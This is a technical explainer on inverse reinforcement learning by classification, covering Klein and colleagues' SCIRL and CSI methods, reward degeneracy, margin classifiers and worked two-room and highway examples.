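# Inverse reinforcement learning by classification and regression

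## Decision problems, expert demonstrations and classifiers

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring a reward function from behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a person specifies a reward for each situation or action, expressed as a number, and an algorithm searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward over time. In the inverse problem, an expert demonstrates a task, and an algorithm searches for a reward under which the demonstrated behaviour would be the best available.

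One reason not to simply copy an expert's behaviour is that the copy can fail where the expert's goal would still apply. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) points out that what is optimal for the expert may not be optimal for a robot with a different body or different dynamics. Writing the reward by hand is also hard. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) give the example of highway driving, where a driver trades off speed, following distance, choice of lane and much else. Both were competent drivers, but they did not believe they could specify the right weights.

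Most methods propose a reward, compute the best behaviour for it, compare that behaviour with the expert's, then adjust the reward and repeat. Between 2011 and 2014 Edouard Klein, Matthieu Geist, Bilal Piot and Olivier Pietquin, working mainly in Metz and Nancy, instead trained an ordinary classifier to predict the expert's actions and derived a reward from the numbers the classifier computes to make those predictions.

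### Markov decision processes

The standard model of a sequential task is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities $p(s'|s,a)$ for reaching state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a reward function $R(s,a)$ and a discount factor $\gamma \in [0,1)$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for picking an action in each state. The demonstrations come from the expert policy $\pi_E$.

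The discount factor shrinks rewards that arrive later: a reward $t$ steps ahead counts for $\gamma^t$ of its face value, which keeps the sum over an endless future finite. The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected discounted sum of rewards for starting in $s$ and following $\pi$. Since the future after one step is just the same problem started one step later, the sum folds up into a recursion, the Bellman equation:

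$$V^\pi(s) = R(s,\pi(s)) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,\pi(s))\, V^\pi(s').$$

Now let the agent choose its first action freely and follow $\pi$ only afterwards. The expected discounted reward is then the action-value function, or Q-function:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\, V^\pi(s').$$

A policy is greedy with respect to a Q-function if in every state it takes the action with the highest action-value. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value in any state. A policy is optimal if and only if it is greedy with respect to its own Q-function, so optimality can be tested by computing the policy's action-values and checking whether any action in any state has a higher value than the one the policy takes.

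The stationary distribution of a policy $\pi$ is the share of time that an agent following $\pi$ spends in each state in the long run. It is the distribution $\rho$ that satisfies $\rho^\top P_\pi = \rho^\top$, where $P_\pi$ is the matrix of transition probabilities under $\pi$.

A two-room example illustrates all of this. The agent can "stay" in its current room or "switch" to the other, and both actions always succeed. The discount factor is 0.5. Each room has one indicator feature, equal to 1 in that room and 0 in the other, so a reward is a pair of weights, $\theta_1$ for each step in room 1 and $\theta_2$ for each step in room 2. The expert switches in room 1 and stays in room 2, and the demonstration consists of those two choices.

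The expert's values take a line of arithmetic. Staying in room 2 forever brings $\theta_2(1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \dots) = 2\theta_2$. Starting in room 1 brings $\theta_1$ and then half of $2\theta_2$, which makes $\theta_1 + \theta_2$. The action-values follow:

| Room and action | Next room | Action-value under the expert policy | With $\theta = (0,1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, switch (expert) | 2 | $\theta_1 + \theta_2$ | 1 |
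| 1, stay | 1 | $1.5\,\theta_1 + 0.5\,\theta_2$ | 0.5 |
| 2, stay (expert) | 2 | $2\,\theta_2$ | 2 |
| 2, switch | 1 | $0.5\,\theta_1 + 1.5\,\theta_2$ | 1.5 |

With a reward of 0 in room 1 and 1 in room 2, the expert's action has the highest value in both rooms, so the expert is optimal. The stationary distribution puts all its weight on room 2, because an expert who starts in room 1 leaves immediately and never returns.

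Attaching the reward to rooms alone limits which policies it can single out. In his doctoral thesis, *Contributions à l'apprentissage par renforcement inverse*, Klein (2013) showed this using a two-state world with the same two actions, where no reward on states alone can single out the policy that always switches. If one room gives more reward, the agent should stay there. If both give the same reward, every policy is optimal. For this reason, Klein defined rewards on state-action pairs.

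### The inverse problem and the zero reward

The inverse problem, which Stuart Russell posed in 1998, is to find a reward $\hat R$ for which the expert policy is optimal or nearly so, assuming that the policy is optimal for some unknown reward $R_E$. The transition probabilities may or may not be available.

The problem has too many solutions. If $\theta_1 = \theta_2 = 0$ in the two-room example, every entry in the table is 0. No action is better than the expert's, so the expert is optimal, but so is an agent that acts at random. Any constant reward, including zero, makes every behaviour optimal in any decision process.

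Excluding constant rewards still leaves many possibilities. The table shows that the expert is optimal exactly when $\theta_2 \ge \theta_1$, which admits (0, 1), but also (0, 1000) and (−5, −4). From the demonstration we learn that room 2 is no worse than room 1, but not how much better it is or whether either room is pleasant. More data would not help, since the two choices already make up the whole policy. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, credit Russell with the observation that the reward stays undetermined even under perfect information about optimal behaviour. Recent work such as *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) calls all the rewards that fit the demonstration the "feasible set", which in the two-room example is half of the plane.

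Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, called this difficulty degeneracy. Their heuristic remedy was to prefer, from the rewards that fit, one that separates the expert's policy as sharply as possible from the alternatives. The degeneracy also depends on assumptions about the expert. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) argues that the constant reward no longer fits every policy in the maximum-entropy model, where the expert chooses actions at random but is more likely to choose better ones.

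Ill-posedness also makes success hard to measure. Ideally, one would train an agent on $\hat R$ and measure how much worse it does than the expert under the true reward, but outside toy problems nobody knows the true reward. One can instead estimate how far the expert falls short of the optimum under $\hat R$, but as Klein noted, the zero reward scores perfectly on this test. When a method does well on it, one therefore still needs a separate reason to believe that the method has not found a trivial answer.

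### The cost of the iterative methods

Abbeel and Ng avoided the ambiguity by not trying to recover the true reward. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, $R(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$. The value of a policy from its starting state is then $w \cdot \mu(\pi)$, where $\mu(\pi)$ is the expected discounted sum of the features of the states it visits. If two policies have nearly the same $\mu$, they have nearly the same value for any weights of bounded size. It is therefore enough to find a policy whose $\mu$ matches the expert's, without recovering $w$.

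Their projection method does this in rounds. It starts with an arbitrary policy and computes its $\mu$. It uses the difference between the expert's $\mu$ and this one as the weights of a provisional reward, then computes the optimal policy for that reward and that policy's $\mu$. Next, it finds the point closest to the expert's $\mu$ on the line through the old point and the new one, and uses the remaining difference as the weights of the next reward. It stops when the difference is small enough.

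Starting in room 1, the two-room expert has $\mu = (1, 1)$, and a policy that always stays has $\mu = (2, 0)$. Subtracting the second from the first gives the reward (−1, 1), which penalises room 1 and favours room 2. The expert's policy is optimal for this reward, so the method finishes after one round.

Larger problems are less kind, because the middle step of every round is a complete reinforcement learning problem. Abbeel and Ng proved that with $k$ features and tolerance $\epsilon$ the number of rounds is at most of the order of

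$$\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)^2 \epsilon^2} \log \frac{k}{(1-\gamma)\epsilon}.$$

Halving the tolerance roughly quadruples this bound, and raising the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies it by more than a hundred. The bound is for the worst case, and actual figures are lower in practice. Klein, Geist and colleagues (2012), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Structured Classification*, ran the projection method for 70 rounds in a simulation of a busy three-lane highway. They gave no exact timings, but estimated that this took about a hundred times as long as one run of their own classification method. They also gave the projection method an exact model of the simulator. Klein observed that without a model, each round needs either a large, varied dataset or access to a simulator or the real system.

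Abbeel and Ng's algorithm gives the user a collection of policies. They acknowledged that the rewards found along the way need not resemble the expert's.

Klein found the same loop in most of the methods that followed, although their mathematics differed considerably, and *Principles of Robot Autonomy* still presents alternating updates of reward and policy as the usual procedure. One early exception, a 2011 relative-entropy method by Boularias, Kober and Peters, avoids solving the control problem, but Klein and colleagues pointed out that it needs trajectories from a policy other than the expert's.

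### Classifiers, scores and margins

Multiclass classification assigns one of finitely many labels to an input, such as a digit to an image of handwriting. A learning algorithm receives examples with their correct labels and returns a decision rule. For imitation, the inputs are states and the labels are actions. The classification error is the probability that the rule's action differs from the expert's in a state drawn from those the expert visits.

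The restriction to states that the expert visits matters. In the two-room example, the stationary distribution assigns zero probability to room 1, so a rule that always stays has a classification error of zero. But an agent that follows this rule will never leave room 1 if it starts there.

Many classifiers work through a score function. They compute a number for every pair of input and label and output the label with the highest score. In the linear case the score is $w \cdot \psi(s,a)$, where $\psi(s,a)$ is a vector of features of the pair and $w$ a vector of weights, which the algorithm learns. To train the weights, Klein and colleagues used the large-margin loss, which asks for more than the right answer: the expert's action must beat every other action by a set amount. With examples $(s_i, a_i)$ for $i = 1, \dots, N$, the algorithm minimises

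$$J(w) = \frac1N \sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big( \max_a \big[\, w \cdot \psi(s_i,a) + L(s_i,a) \,\big] - w \cdot \psi(s_i,a_i) \Big) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2 .$$

The margin $L(s_i,a)$ is 0 for the expert's action and 1 for any other. The last term, with $\lambda > 0$, keeps the weights small. To minimise $J$, the algorithm finds the action with the highest score plus margin for each example. If that action is not the expert's, the algorithm shifts the weights slightly towards the features of the expert's action and away from those of the other action.

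If the classifier has one weight for each of the four pairs of room and action, each weight is that pair's score. With all weights at zero, each example has a loss of 1. The loss falls to zero once the expert's action scores 1 more than the other action. For any $\lambda$ up to 1, the training objective is smallest when the expert's action scores +½ and the other −½ in both rooms.

Without the margin, the minimum of $J$ would lie at $w = 0$, where all actions tie and none counts as a mistake. This solution corresponds to the zero reward. The large-margin loss penalizes ties, which is a large part of why a classifier is attractive for the inverse problem.

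### Reduction to supervised learning

A reduction recasts a hard problem as a better understood one, so that any solver for the second also yields an answer to the first. Ideally, a theorem guarantees that a small error on the familiar problem leads to only a small error on the original. Treating imitation as classification is such a reduction, and it gives access to decades of work on classifiers. But Klein argued that in a state unlike those in the demonstrations, the agent has no information about what the expert would do or what the task is. One remedy is to demonstrate nearly every situation. Klein cites an off-road vehicle from 2006 that learned to steer directly from camera images, for which Yann LeCun and colleagues had to collect close to a hundred thousand examples.

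Reducing inverse reinforcement learning to classification takes a further idea, because a classifier returns decisions and the user wants a reward. Score-based classifiers and greedy policies both choose the action with the highest score or value. *Around Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Score-based Classification*, a summary of the group's work, calls this similarity curious. SCIRL (structured classification for inverse reinforcement learning) builds the expert's expected future features into the classifier, so that the learned weights are reward weights. CSI (cascaded supervised inverse reinforcement learning) trains a classifier first and then fits a reward to its scores by regression. Both methods avoid solving control problems repeatedly to find the reward. Training an agent to act on that reward still requires solving one control problem at the end, and this step gave Klein trouble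 in his first attempts at real applications.

The group had first tried to improve the loop. In 2011 Klein, Geist and Pietquin presented a way to estimate a policy's expected features from a fixed set of recordings, without a simulator. On a simulated inverted pendulum, an iterative method using these estimates did as well as one that used the simulator's figures. Klein inferred that the remaining errors came from solving a control problem in every round, and he looked for algorithms that avoided this step. SCIRL followed in 2012 and CSI in 2013.

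## Classifier scores read as action-values

SCIRL and CSI both start from the likeness between score-based classifiers and greedy policies. If a classifier learns a score function $q(s,a)$ from the demonstrations, its decision rule $\pi_C$ satisfies

$$\pi_C(s) \in \arg\max_a q(s,a).$$

An expert who is optimal for an unknown reward $R_E$ obeys a rule of the same form,

$$\pi_E(s) \in \arg\max_a Q^{\pi_E}_{R_E}(s,a),$$

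where the subscript indicates which reward the action-values refer to. Klein therefore treated the score function as the same type of object as an action-value function, which makes the classifier's decision rule a greedy policy. The comparison covers most classifiers but not all of them. A decision tree, for example, reaches its label through a series of questions about the input and needs no scores.

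If the scores are the expert's action-values for some reward $R$, and the classifier picks the expert's action in every state, then the expert's policy is greedy with respect to its own action-values under $R$. The policy is therefore optimal for $R$, so $R$ solves the inverse problem. If the classifier makes a few mistakes, or its scores are only close to action-values, the expert may still be nearly optimal for $R$.

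The assumption that the classifier's scores are action-values is doubtful. An action-value adds up rewards over the whole future, whereas the training set lists only immediate choices, without the states that followed them. As Klein put it, the score function fills the role of an action-value function, but the algorithm learns it without regard for the temporal structure of the task.

### What the classifier leaves undetermined

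The classification error depends only on which action has the highest score in each state. Applying an increasing function to all the scores in a state doesn't change the decisions, even if the function differs between states. The features, the loss and the regularizer (the penalty on large weights) determine everything else about the scores.

The scale of the scores depends on the margin and $\lambda$. In the two-room example, with one weight for each pair of room and action, the expert's action scores 1 higher than the other because the user asked for a margin of 1. With a margin of 2 and a $\lambda$ of at most ½, the gap would be 2. With a margin of 1 and a $\lambda$ of 2, it would be ½. The scale doesn't matter for the inverse problem, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number multiplies every action-value by that number and leaves the optimal policies unchanged.

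The differences between the rejected actions' scores are harder to read as action-values. A driver on the simulated highway might keep a constant speed where accelerating would cause a collision and swerving would take the car off the road. In Klein's version of the simulator, the expert's reward subtracts 1 for a collision and 0.5 for leaving the road, so the two rejected actions will generally have different action-values. But the training example records only that the driver did neither. If these are the only three actions, each with its own weight in this state, and the penalty on the weights is small, the margin classifier gives a score of ⅔ to the driver's action and −⅓ to each of the others.

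The user can supply the missing spacing between scores by hand. Klein noted that Ben Taskar and colleagues, whose margin classifier he used, allow a smaller margin for alternatives that are nearly as good as the expert's choice. However, a user who can grade the alternatives already knows much of what the reward is supposed to reveal. Klein used the same margin for every alternative, which he found worked fairly well on his test problems. An expert who chooses partly at random provides more information, because the frequency of each action is evidence of how far it falls short of the best one. Later methods exploit this by using log-probabilities as scores.

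That leaves the per-state offset, a number $b(s)$ added to the scores of all actions in one state. It cannot change which action wins there. It cannot change the margin loss either, because that loss contains only differences between scores in the same state:

$$\big[q(s,a) + b(s)\big] - \big[q(s,a') + b(s)\big] = q(s,a) - q(s,a').$$

A classifier can therefore fit the demonstrations perfectly with any offsets. The offsets matter for action-values, however, because all of a state's actions have high values when its future is good and low values when its future is bad.

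### Two score tables for the two rooms

Here are two sets of scores for the two-room example.

| Room and action | Next room | Table A | Table B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, switch (expert) | 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1, stay | 1 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 2, stay (expert) | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 2, switch | 1 | −0.5 | 1 |

Table A is the margin classifier's solution from earlier. In both rooms, both tables score the expert's action higher by 1, so both have a margin loss of zero. The classifier's solution is A because the algorithm also penalizes large weights, and the squares of the scores add up to 1 in A and 6 in B. Adding $b$ to both scores in one room of A would raise that sum by $2b^2$, so the scores in each room of the solution sum to zero. This would happen in any problem with the same features and penalty, whatever the rooms were like.

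Table B is the expert's action-value function for a reward of −1 in room 1 and +1 in room 2. Putting $\theta_1 = -1$ and $\theta_2 = 1$ into the earlier formulas for the expert's action-values gives the four entries of B.

No reward that depends on the room alone can produce table A. Let the rewards in rooms 1 and 2 be $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$. The expert's action in room 2 has the value $2\theta_2$, which must be 0.5 to match A, so $\theta_2 = 0.25$. The expert's action in room 1 has the value $\theta_1 + \theta_2$, which must also be 0.5, so $\theta_1 = 0.25$. But when the rewards are equal, every action in every room is worth 0.5, while A has −0.5 for the two rejected actions.

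The conflict is between the gaps and the levels. For any reward on rooms alone, the expert's action beats the other one by

$$\tfrac12(\theta_2 - \theta_1)$$

in both rooms. A gap of 1 therefore requires room 2 to pay 2 more per step than room 1. The expert's value in room 2 then also exceeds its value in room 1 by 2, since $2\theta_2 - (\theta_1 + \theta_2) = \theta_2 - \theta_1$. Table B has this difference, with 2 in one room and 0 in the other. In table A the expert's action scores 0.5 in both rooms, as if an agent already in the better room were no better off than one that still had to get there.

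Subtracting A from B leaves −0.5 for both actions in room 1 and +1.5 for both actions in room 2. The tables differ only by these per-state offsets, which contain the information about how good each room is. Only the difference of 2 between the offsets matters, because their common level is arbitrary. For instance, adding 1 to the reward in both rooms adds 2 to every entry of B without changing the decisions or the gaps.

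These offsets can't be computed from the training pairs alone, because they depend on where the actions lead, which the pairs don't record. Suppose "switch" now keeps the agent where it is and "stay" moves it to the other room. An expert who still chooses "switch" in room 1 and "stay" in room 2 now remains in room 1 and leaves room 2, so room 1 must be at least as good for this expert. The classifier receives the same two examples as before and returns the same table A. But with a reward of +1 in room 1 and −1 in room 2, the offsets that turn A into action-values are swapped, to +1.5 in room 1 and −0.5 in room 2.

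SCIRL uses that knowledge before it trains the classifier. It allows only scores that are the expert's action-values for some weighting of the reward features. With one feature per room, this rules out table A. *A cascaded supervised learning approach to inverse reinforcement learning* (Klein, Piot and colleagues, 2013) introduced CSI, which does not restrict the scores and uses the transitions only in the regression step. CSI can work with table A because it allows the reward to depend on the action as well as the state. Every table of scores is then the expert's action-value function for some reward, and any arbitrariness in the offsets carries over into the reward.

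### Whole policies as labels

Earlier work had already connected classification with decision processes. In *Maximum Margin Planning*, Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006) wanted mobile robots to plan routes the way a human teacher would. A route planner needs a map that assigns a cost to every location, and engineers often set those costs by hand and adjusted them until the robot behaved properly. Maximum margin planning learns the costs from example routes instead.

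Its inputs are entire decision processes, such as a map with terrain features for every cell, and its labels are entire policies or routes. The score of a policy is $w \cdot F\mu$, where $\mu$ lists how often the policy visits each state-action pair, $F$ contains the features of those pairs and $w$ is the weight vector. This score is the policy's expected total reward under $w$, so it is a value by construction. Training adjusts $w$ so that the demonstrated policy scores higher than every other policy, by a margin that grows with how far the other policy deviates from the demonstration.

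The two-room example has one input, the two-room world, and four possible labels. The agent starts in room 1, and the margin is the discounted number of steps at which a policy takes a different action from the expert. A policy that always stays differs at every step, so its margin is 2. It spends 2 discounted steps in room 1, whereas the expert spends 1 in each room, so the expert's lead over it is $\theta_2 - \theta_1$. A policy that always switches differs only in room 2, so its margin is ⅔, and the expert's lead over it is $\tfrac13(\theta_2 - \theta_1)$. The remaining policy stays in room 1 and never reaches room 2, where it would switch, so it gives the same condition as always staying. All the conditions reduce to $\theta_2 - \theta_1 \ge 2$. The smallest weights that satisfy this are −1 and +1, so maximum margin planning finds the reward behind table B.

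This requires a lot of computation. The number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states, so the algorithm cannot check them one by one. To find the strongest competing policy, it solves the decision process, with the margin added to the current reward, once for every training map at every update of the weights. Ratliff and colleagues reduced the computation by using A*, a fast algorithm for finding shortest paths. Klein and colleagues took the form of their training objective from this method, but their maximum is over the few actions available in a state, which an algorithm can compare directly.

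Ratliff and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict the next move from the current state. They gave it the same terrain features as the planner, plus the distance and direction to the goal. It typically predicted 70 to 85 per cent of moves correctly, yet its routes matched the teacher's poorly. This is less surprising when errors are counted over a whole route. If they were independent, a classifier that is right 85 per cent of the time would complete a twenty-move route without a mistake about once in 25 attempts. The comparison is not quite fair, because they found it difficult to design good features for the classifier, and a better set might have helped. Maximum margin planning learned to follow roads in another region from only one example route on a satellite image, and learned to keep to the trees from one different example.

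### Similarity between states

Melo and Lopes (2010), in *Learning from Demonstration Using MDP Induced Metrics*, kept states as the classifier's inputs and used the decision process to define its kernel, the function that measures how similar two states are. Examples from similar states therefore count most when the classifier labels a new state.

The choice of features determines how a demonstration in one state affects the scores in others. With a separate weight for every state, it has no effect on them. For continuous problems, Klein used bell-shaped features spread over the state space, so that states with similar coordinates share weights. But two positions on either side of a wall have similar coordinates and may lead to very different futures. Klein acknowledged that a designer can build knowledge of such walls into the features by hand, which was the kind of work he hoped to avoid.

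*Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (2012) defines the distance between states using the decision process's rewards and transitions. Its metrics are based on bisimulation, under which two states are equivalent if every action brings the same reward in both and leads with the same probabilities to equivalent states. The metrics extend this equivalence to degrees of similarity, and the paper proves bounds that relate the distance between states to their optimal values.

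Melo and Lopes used a metric of this general kind and reported that their classifier generalized better than supervised methods that ignore the decision process. It generalized about as well as methods based on inverse reinforcement learning, with much less online computation. Klein and colleagues objected that the metric is hard to compute. The method also produces a policy but no reward. A kernel can improve decisions in states the expert never visited, but the offsets needed to read the scores as action-values remain undetermined.

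## Structured classification with the expert's feature expectations

No reward defined on rooms could produce table A, because the classifier that produced it had a free weight for every pair of room and action. SCIRL gives the classifier fewer weights and different features. For any weights it learns, the classifier's scores are then the expert's action-values for the reward defined by those weights.

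### Reward weights as classifier weights

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of $p$ known features of the state, $R_\theta(s) = \theta \cdot \phi(s)$. The expert's action-value is the expected discounted sum of such rewards. Since the weights are the same at every step, they factor out of the sum:

$$Q^{\pi_E}_\theta(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t\, \theta \cdot \phi(S_t)\Big] = \theta \cdot \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \phi(S_t)\Big] = \theta \cdot \mu^E(s,a).$$

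Both expectations are over trajectories that start in $s$ with action $a$ and follow the expert afterwards. The vector $\mu^E(s,a)$ is the feature expectation. Abbeel and Ng's $\mu(\pi)$ is the same kind of sum, computed from the starting state for each of many policies. SCIRL needs only the expert's feature expectations, but it needs them for each action in each demonstrated state.

A linear classifier scores each action by $w \cdot \psi(s,a)$, where the user chooses the features $\psi$. If $\psi$ is the expert's feature expectations $\mu^E$, the score is the expert's action-value for the reward $w \cdot \phi(s)$. The expert's policy is therefore optimal for that reward if the learned weights give the expert's action the highest score in every state.

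Later work usually calls $\mu^E$ the successor features of the expert's policy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) traces the idea to a 1993 paper by Peter Dayan, and its use for transfer between tasks to André Barreto and colleagues in 2017. In transfer, the tasks share their dynamics and differ only in $\theta$, so an agent that knows a policy's successor features can compute the policy's value on a new task by multiplying them by the new $\theta$. SCIRL also separates the dynamics from the goal, but in SCIRL $\theta$ is unknown.

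### The algorithm and its objective

The user first estimates $\mu^E(s_i,a)$ for every demonstrated state $s_i$ and every action $a$. The user then trains a linear classifier on the pairs $(s_i,a_i)$, with these estimates as features, to get a weight vector $\theta$. SCIRL outputs the reward $R_\theta(s) = \theta \cdot \phi(s)$.

Any classifier with linear scores will do, for example a multiclass support vector machine. Klein and colleagues used the large-margin loss, which with the new features becomes

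$$J(\theta) = \frac1N \sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big( \max_a \big[\, \theta \cdot \mu^E(s_i,a) + L(s_i,a) \,\big] - \theta \cdot \mu^E(s_i,a_i) \Big) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert \theta \rVert^2 .$$

This function is convex and has a single minimum, but the maximum inside it creates kinks where no gradient exists. A subgradient, the slope of any plane that touches the function from below, serves in its place. To compute one, the algorithm finds the action with the highest score plus margin in each example,

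$$a_i^* \in \arg\max_a \big[\, \theta \cdot \mu^E(s_i,a) + L(s_i,a) \,\big],$$

and then takes

$$\frac1N \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big( \mu^E(s_i,a_i^*) - \mu^E(s_i,a_i) \big) + \lambda \theta .$$

Each update moves $\theta$ a small step in the opposite direction. If $a_i^*$ differs from the expert's action, the update raises the weights of features that are more frequent after the expert's action and lowers the weights of those more frequent after $a_i^*$.

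Suppose a driver brakes behind a slow car, and keeping the same speed would lead to a collision three steps later. The feature expectation of keeping the speed then contains the collision feature, discounted by $\gamma^3$, so the update lowers the weight for collisions. A plain classifier with features of the current state could learn to brake there, but its update would not connect the decision with collisions.

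Component $j$ of $\mu^E$ is the action-value function of the expert's policy when the reward is $\phi_j$ alone. Estimating $\mu^E$ therefore requires policy evaluation for $p$ different rewards. This can be laborious, but it does not require searching for a better policy.

If the transition probabilities are known, one matrix inversion gives all $p$ components exactly. With a simulator and an expert who can act in it, the user can start in each demonstrated state, take each action once, let the expert continue, and average the features over several such rollouts. Least-squares temporal differences needs only recorded transitions. It approximates each component by a weighted sum of basis functions and solves a linear system that makes the estimates consistent from one step to the next. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) uses a closely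 related method that fits a matrix to predict the next step's features from the current ones, then sums the predictions over all future steps.

The recorded transitions should include some actions that the expert would not choose. Where they do not, SCIRL has to use a substitute for the missing vectors. The transitions need not form complete trajectories, as *Structured Classification for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Klein, Piot and colleagues, 2012), a workshop version of the method, stressed. After training, the user can discard the feature expectations, because the reward depends only on $\theta$ and $\phi$.

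### The reward for the two rooms

In the two-room example, the features are the room indicators, so $\mu^E$ lists the discounted number of steps spent in each room. For switching out of room 1, this is the expert's (1, 1). An agent that stays in room 1 for one step and then follows the expert gets (1, 0) plus half of (1, 1), which is (1.5, 0.5). The other two vectors are computed the same way.

| Room and action | Feature expectation | Score with $\theta = (-1, 1)$ |
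|---|---|---|
| 1, switch (expert) | (1, 1) | 0 |
| 1, stay | (1.5, 0.5) | −1 |
| 2, stay (expert) | (0, 2) | 2 |
| 2, switch | (0.5, 1.5) | 1 |

In both rooms, subtracting the other action's vector from the expert's gives (−0.5, 0.5), so the expert's action leads to half a step less in room 1 and half a step more in room 2. With a margin of 1, both examples therefore require $\theta_2 - \theta_1 \ge 2$. The smallest weights that satisfy this are $\theta_1 = -1$ and $\theta_2 = 1$.

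Subgradient descent reaches them in two updates. At $\theta = (0,0)$ all scores tie, so the other action scores higher in both rooms once the margin is added. With a step size of 1 and a negligible penalty, the first update moves the weights to (−0.5, 0.5). The expert's action then leads by 0.5, which is less than the margin, so the second update moves the weights to (−1, 1), where the lead equals the margin. For any $\lambda$ up to ½, these weights also minimize $J$ exactly.

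The scores are those in table B. Maximum margin planning found the same reward by comparing whole policies, whereas SCIRL evaluated one policy and compared two actions in each room.

The demonstrations constrain only the difference between the two rooms' rewards, because adding the same number to both leaves the condition unchanged. The rewards sum to zero only because of the penalty on large weights. If the indicator for room 1 were the single feature, a small $\lambda$ would give a reward of −2 in room 1 and necessarily 0 in room 2. This is the same reward lowered by 1, so it leads to the same behaviour.

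The direction of the preference comes from the data, including the dynamics. If we swap the effects of the two actions but keep the expert's labels, the expert's feature expectations become (2, 0) in room 1 and (1, 1) in room 2. Those of the other action are (1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 1.5). The difference is (0.5, −0.5) in both rooms, and SCIRL returns +1 for room 1 and −1 for room 2.

### The 2012 highway experiment

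Klein and colleagues tested SCIRL on their highway simulator. The driver could move left or right, accelerate, brake or keep a constant speed, and could also leave the road on either side. The expert was a program that optimised a handwritten reward, which favoured speed and penalised collisions and leaving the road. Because the experimenters knew this reward, they could measure directly how well each method's policy performed under it.

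They described each situation by 9 horizontal positions and 3 speeds for the driver's car, and 3 horizontal and 9 vertical positions for the closest other car. Each of the 729 combinations has its own indicator feature. They chose these features partly because they carry little information. In an earlier version of the benchmark by Umar Syed and Robert Schapire, the features were so informative that even random positive weights gave acceptable driving.

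SCIRL received $n$ trajectories of $n$ steps each, with $n$ from 3 to 20, or 9 to 400 expert transitions in total. The discount factor was 0.9, and the experimenters repeated every run 50 times. They compared SCIRL with a plain classifier trained on the same data, with Abbeel and Ng's projection method, and with the best policy for a randomly chosen reward. They computed each policy's average value under the expert's reward over all states, including those the expert rarely enters.

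After about 100 transitions, SCIRL matched the projection method, and both were close to the expert. The plain classifier improved with more data, but with 400 transitions it still did worse than SCIRL with about ten. On 400 transitions, SCIRL ran roughly a hundred times faster than the projection method.

SCIRL achieved this with expert-only data. The experimenters estimated the feature expectations for the expert's own actions from the remainder of the single recorded trajectory, and used the substitute for the other actions. Even the estimates for the expert's actions were crude. Klein noted that they get worse towards the end of a trajectory, where few steps remain. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first three steps carry only 27 per cent of the total weight of an infinite trajectory, and the first twenty carry 88 per cent. Klein also noted that a single rollout suits nearly deterministic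 problems better than very random ones.

The comparison with the plain classifier is less impressive than it looks, because no classifier could generalise from the features used. The classifier had a copy of the 729 features for each of the five actions, which makes 3,645 weights. Its five scores therefore remain tied at zero in any state missing from the demonstrations, and 400 transitions can cover at most 400 of the 729 states.

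SCIRL's reward is just as uninformative in unvisited states, because their features never appear in the estimated vectors and so have zero weight at the minimum of $J$. The advantage comes from the last step, computing the optimal policy for the reward. In a later rerun, Klein did this by dynamic programming with the simulator's known dynamics. An agent in an unfamiliar state can then plan a path to states where the reward is high, which the plain classifier can't do because it never received the dynamics.

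A second test in the thesis gives the classifier a better chance. In the mountain-car problem, a car must get out of a valley, and its state is its position and speed. For the classifier, Klein used a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel, which treats nearby states as similar, and he gave SCIRL a grid of bell-shaped features. The demonstrations omitted the region where the car is close to the goal but moving away from it. Klein then started the car anywhere and counted the steps to the goal.

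With 30 expert transitions, SCIRL did better than the support vector machine did with any number up to 300. Once the demonstrations contained a complete trajectory, the policy for SCIRL's reward was nearly as good as the expert's. The final control step again used information beyond the demonstrations, this time from 1,000 random trajectories of five steps. But the relative-entropy method of Boularias, Kober and Peters also used these trajectories, both to find its reward and to optimise it, and its results were closer to the classifier's than to SCIRL's. On the highway, it did only slightly worse than SCIRL.

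The type of reward may explain part of the classifier's difficulty. *Boosted and Reward-regularized Classification for Apprenticeship Learning* (Piot, Geist and Pietquin, 2014) cites an earlier comparison in which classifiers did well when the unknown reward was informative over short horizons, while inverse reinforcement learning did better when rewards were sparse. Mountain car has an extremely sparse reward, because only reaching the goal matters.

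### The limit to linear rewards

The weights factor out of the sum only if the reward is linear in features that the user chose beforehand. Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues (2021) identify this as the method's restriction in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates*. The restriction did not matter on the highway, where one indicator per state can represent any reward on states. In a large problem the user has to choose fewer features than states, and Piot and colleagues warn that this choice depends on the problem and can become very hard.

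In the two rooms, the features are inadequate for an expert who always switches, because no reward on rooms alone can make that policy uniquely optimal. In room 1 the feature expectation is (4/3, 2/3) for switching and (5/3, 1/3) for staying, so the example requires $\theta_2 - \theta_1 \ge 3$. In room 2 the values are mirrored, so the example requires $\theta_1 - \theta_2 \ge 3$. No weights satisfy both conditions. Moving the weights in either direction lowers the loss on one example and raises it on the other, and the penalty then pulls both weights to zero.

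SCIRL therefore returns the zero reward. Klein and colleagues considered this outcome very unlikely because a classifier with zero weights can only guess, but here the classifier can do no better than guess. The failure is visible during training because the loss never falls below 1, however long training runs. Using a feature for each pair of room and action, as the thesis allows, solves the problem. The smallest weights that satisfy both conditions are then +½ for switching and −½ for staying, in either room.

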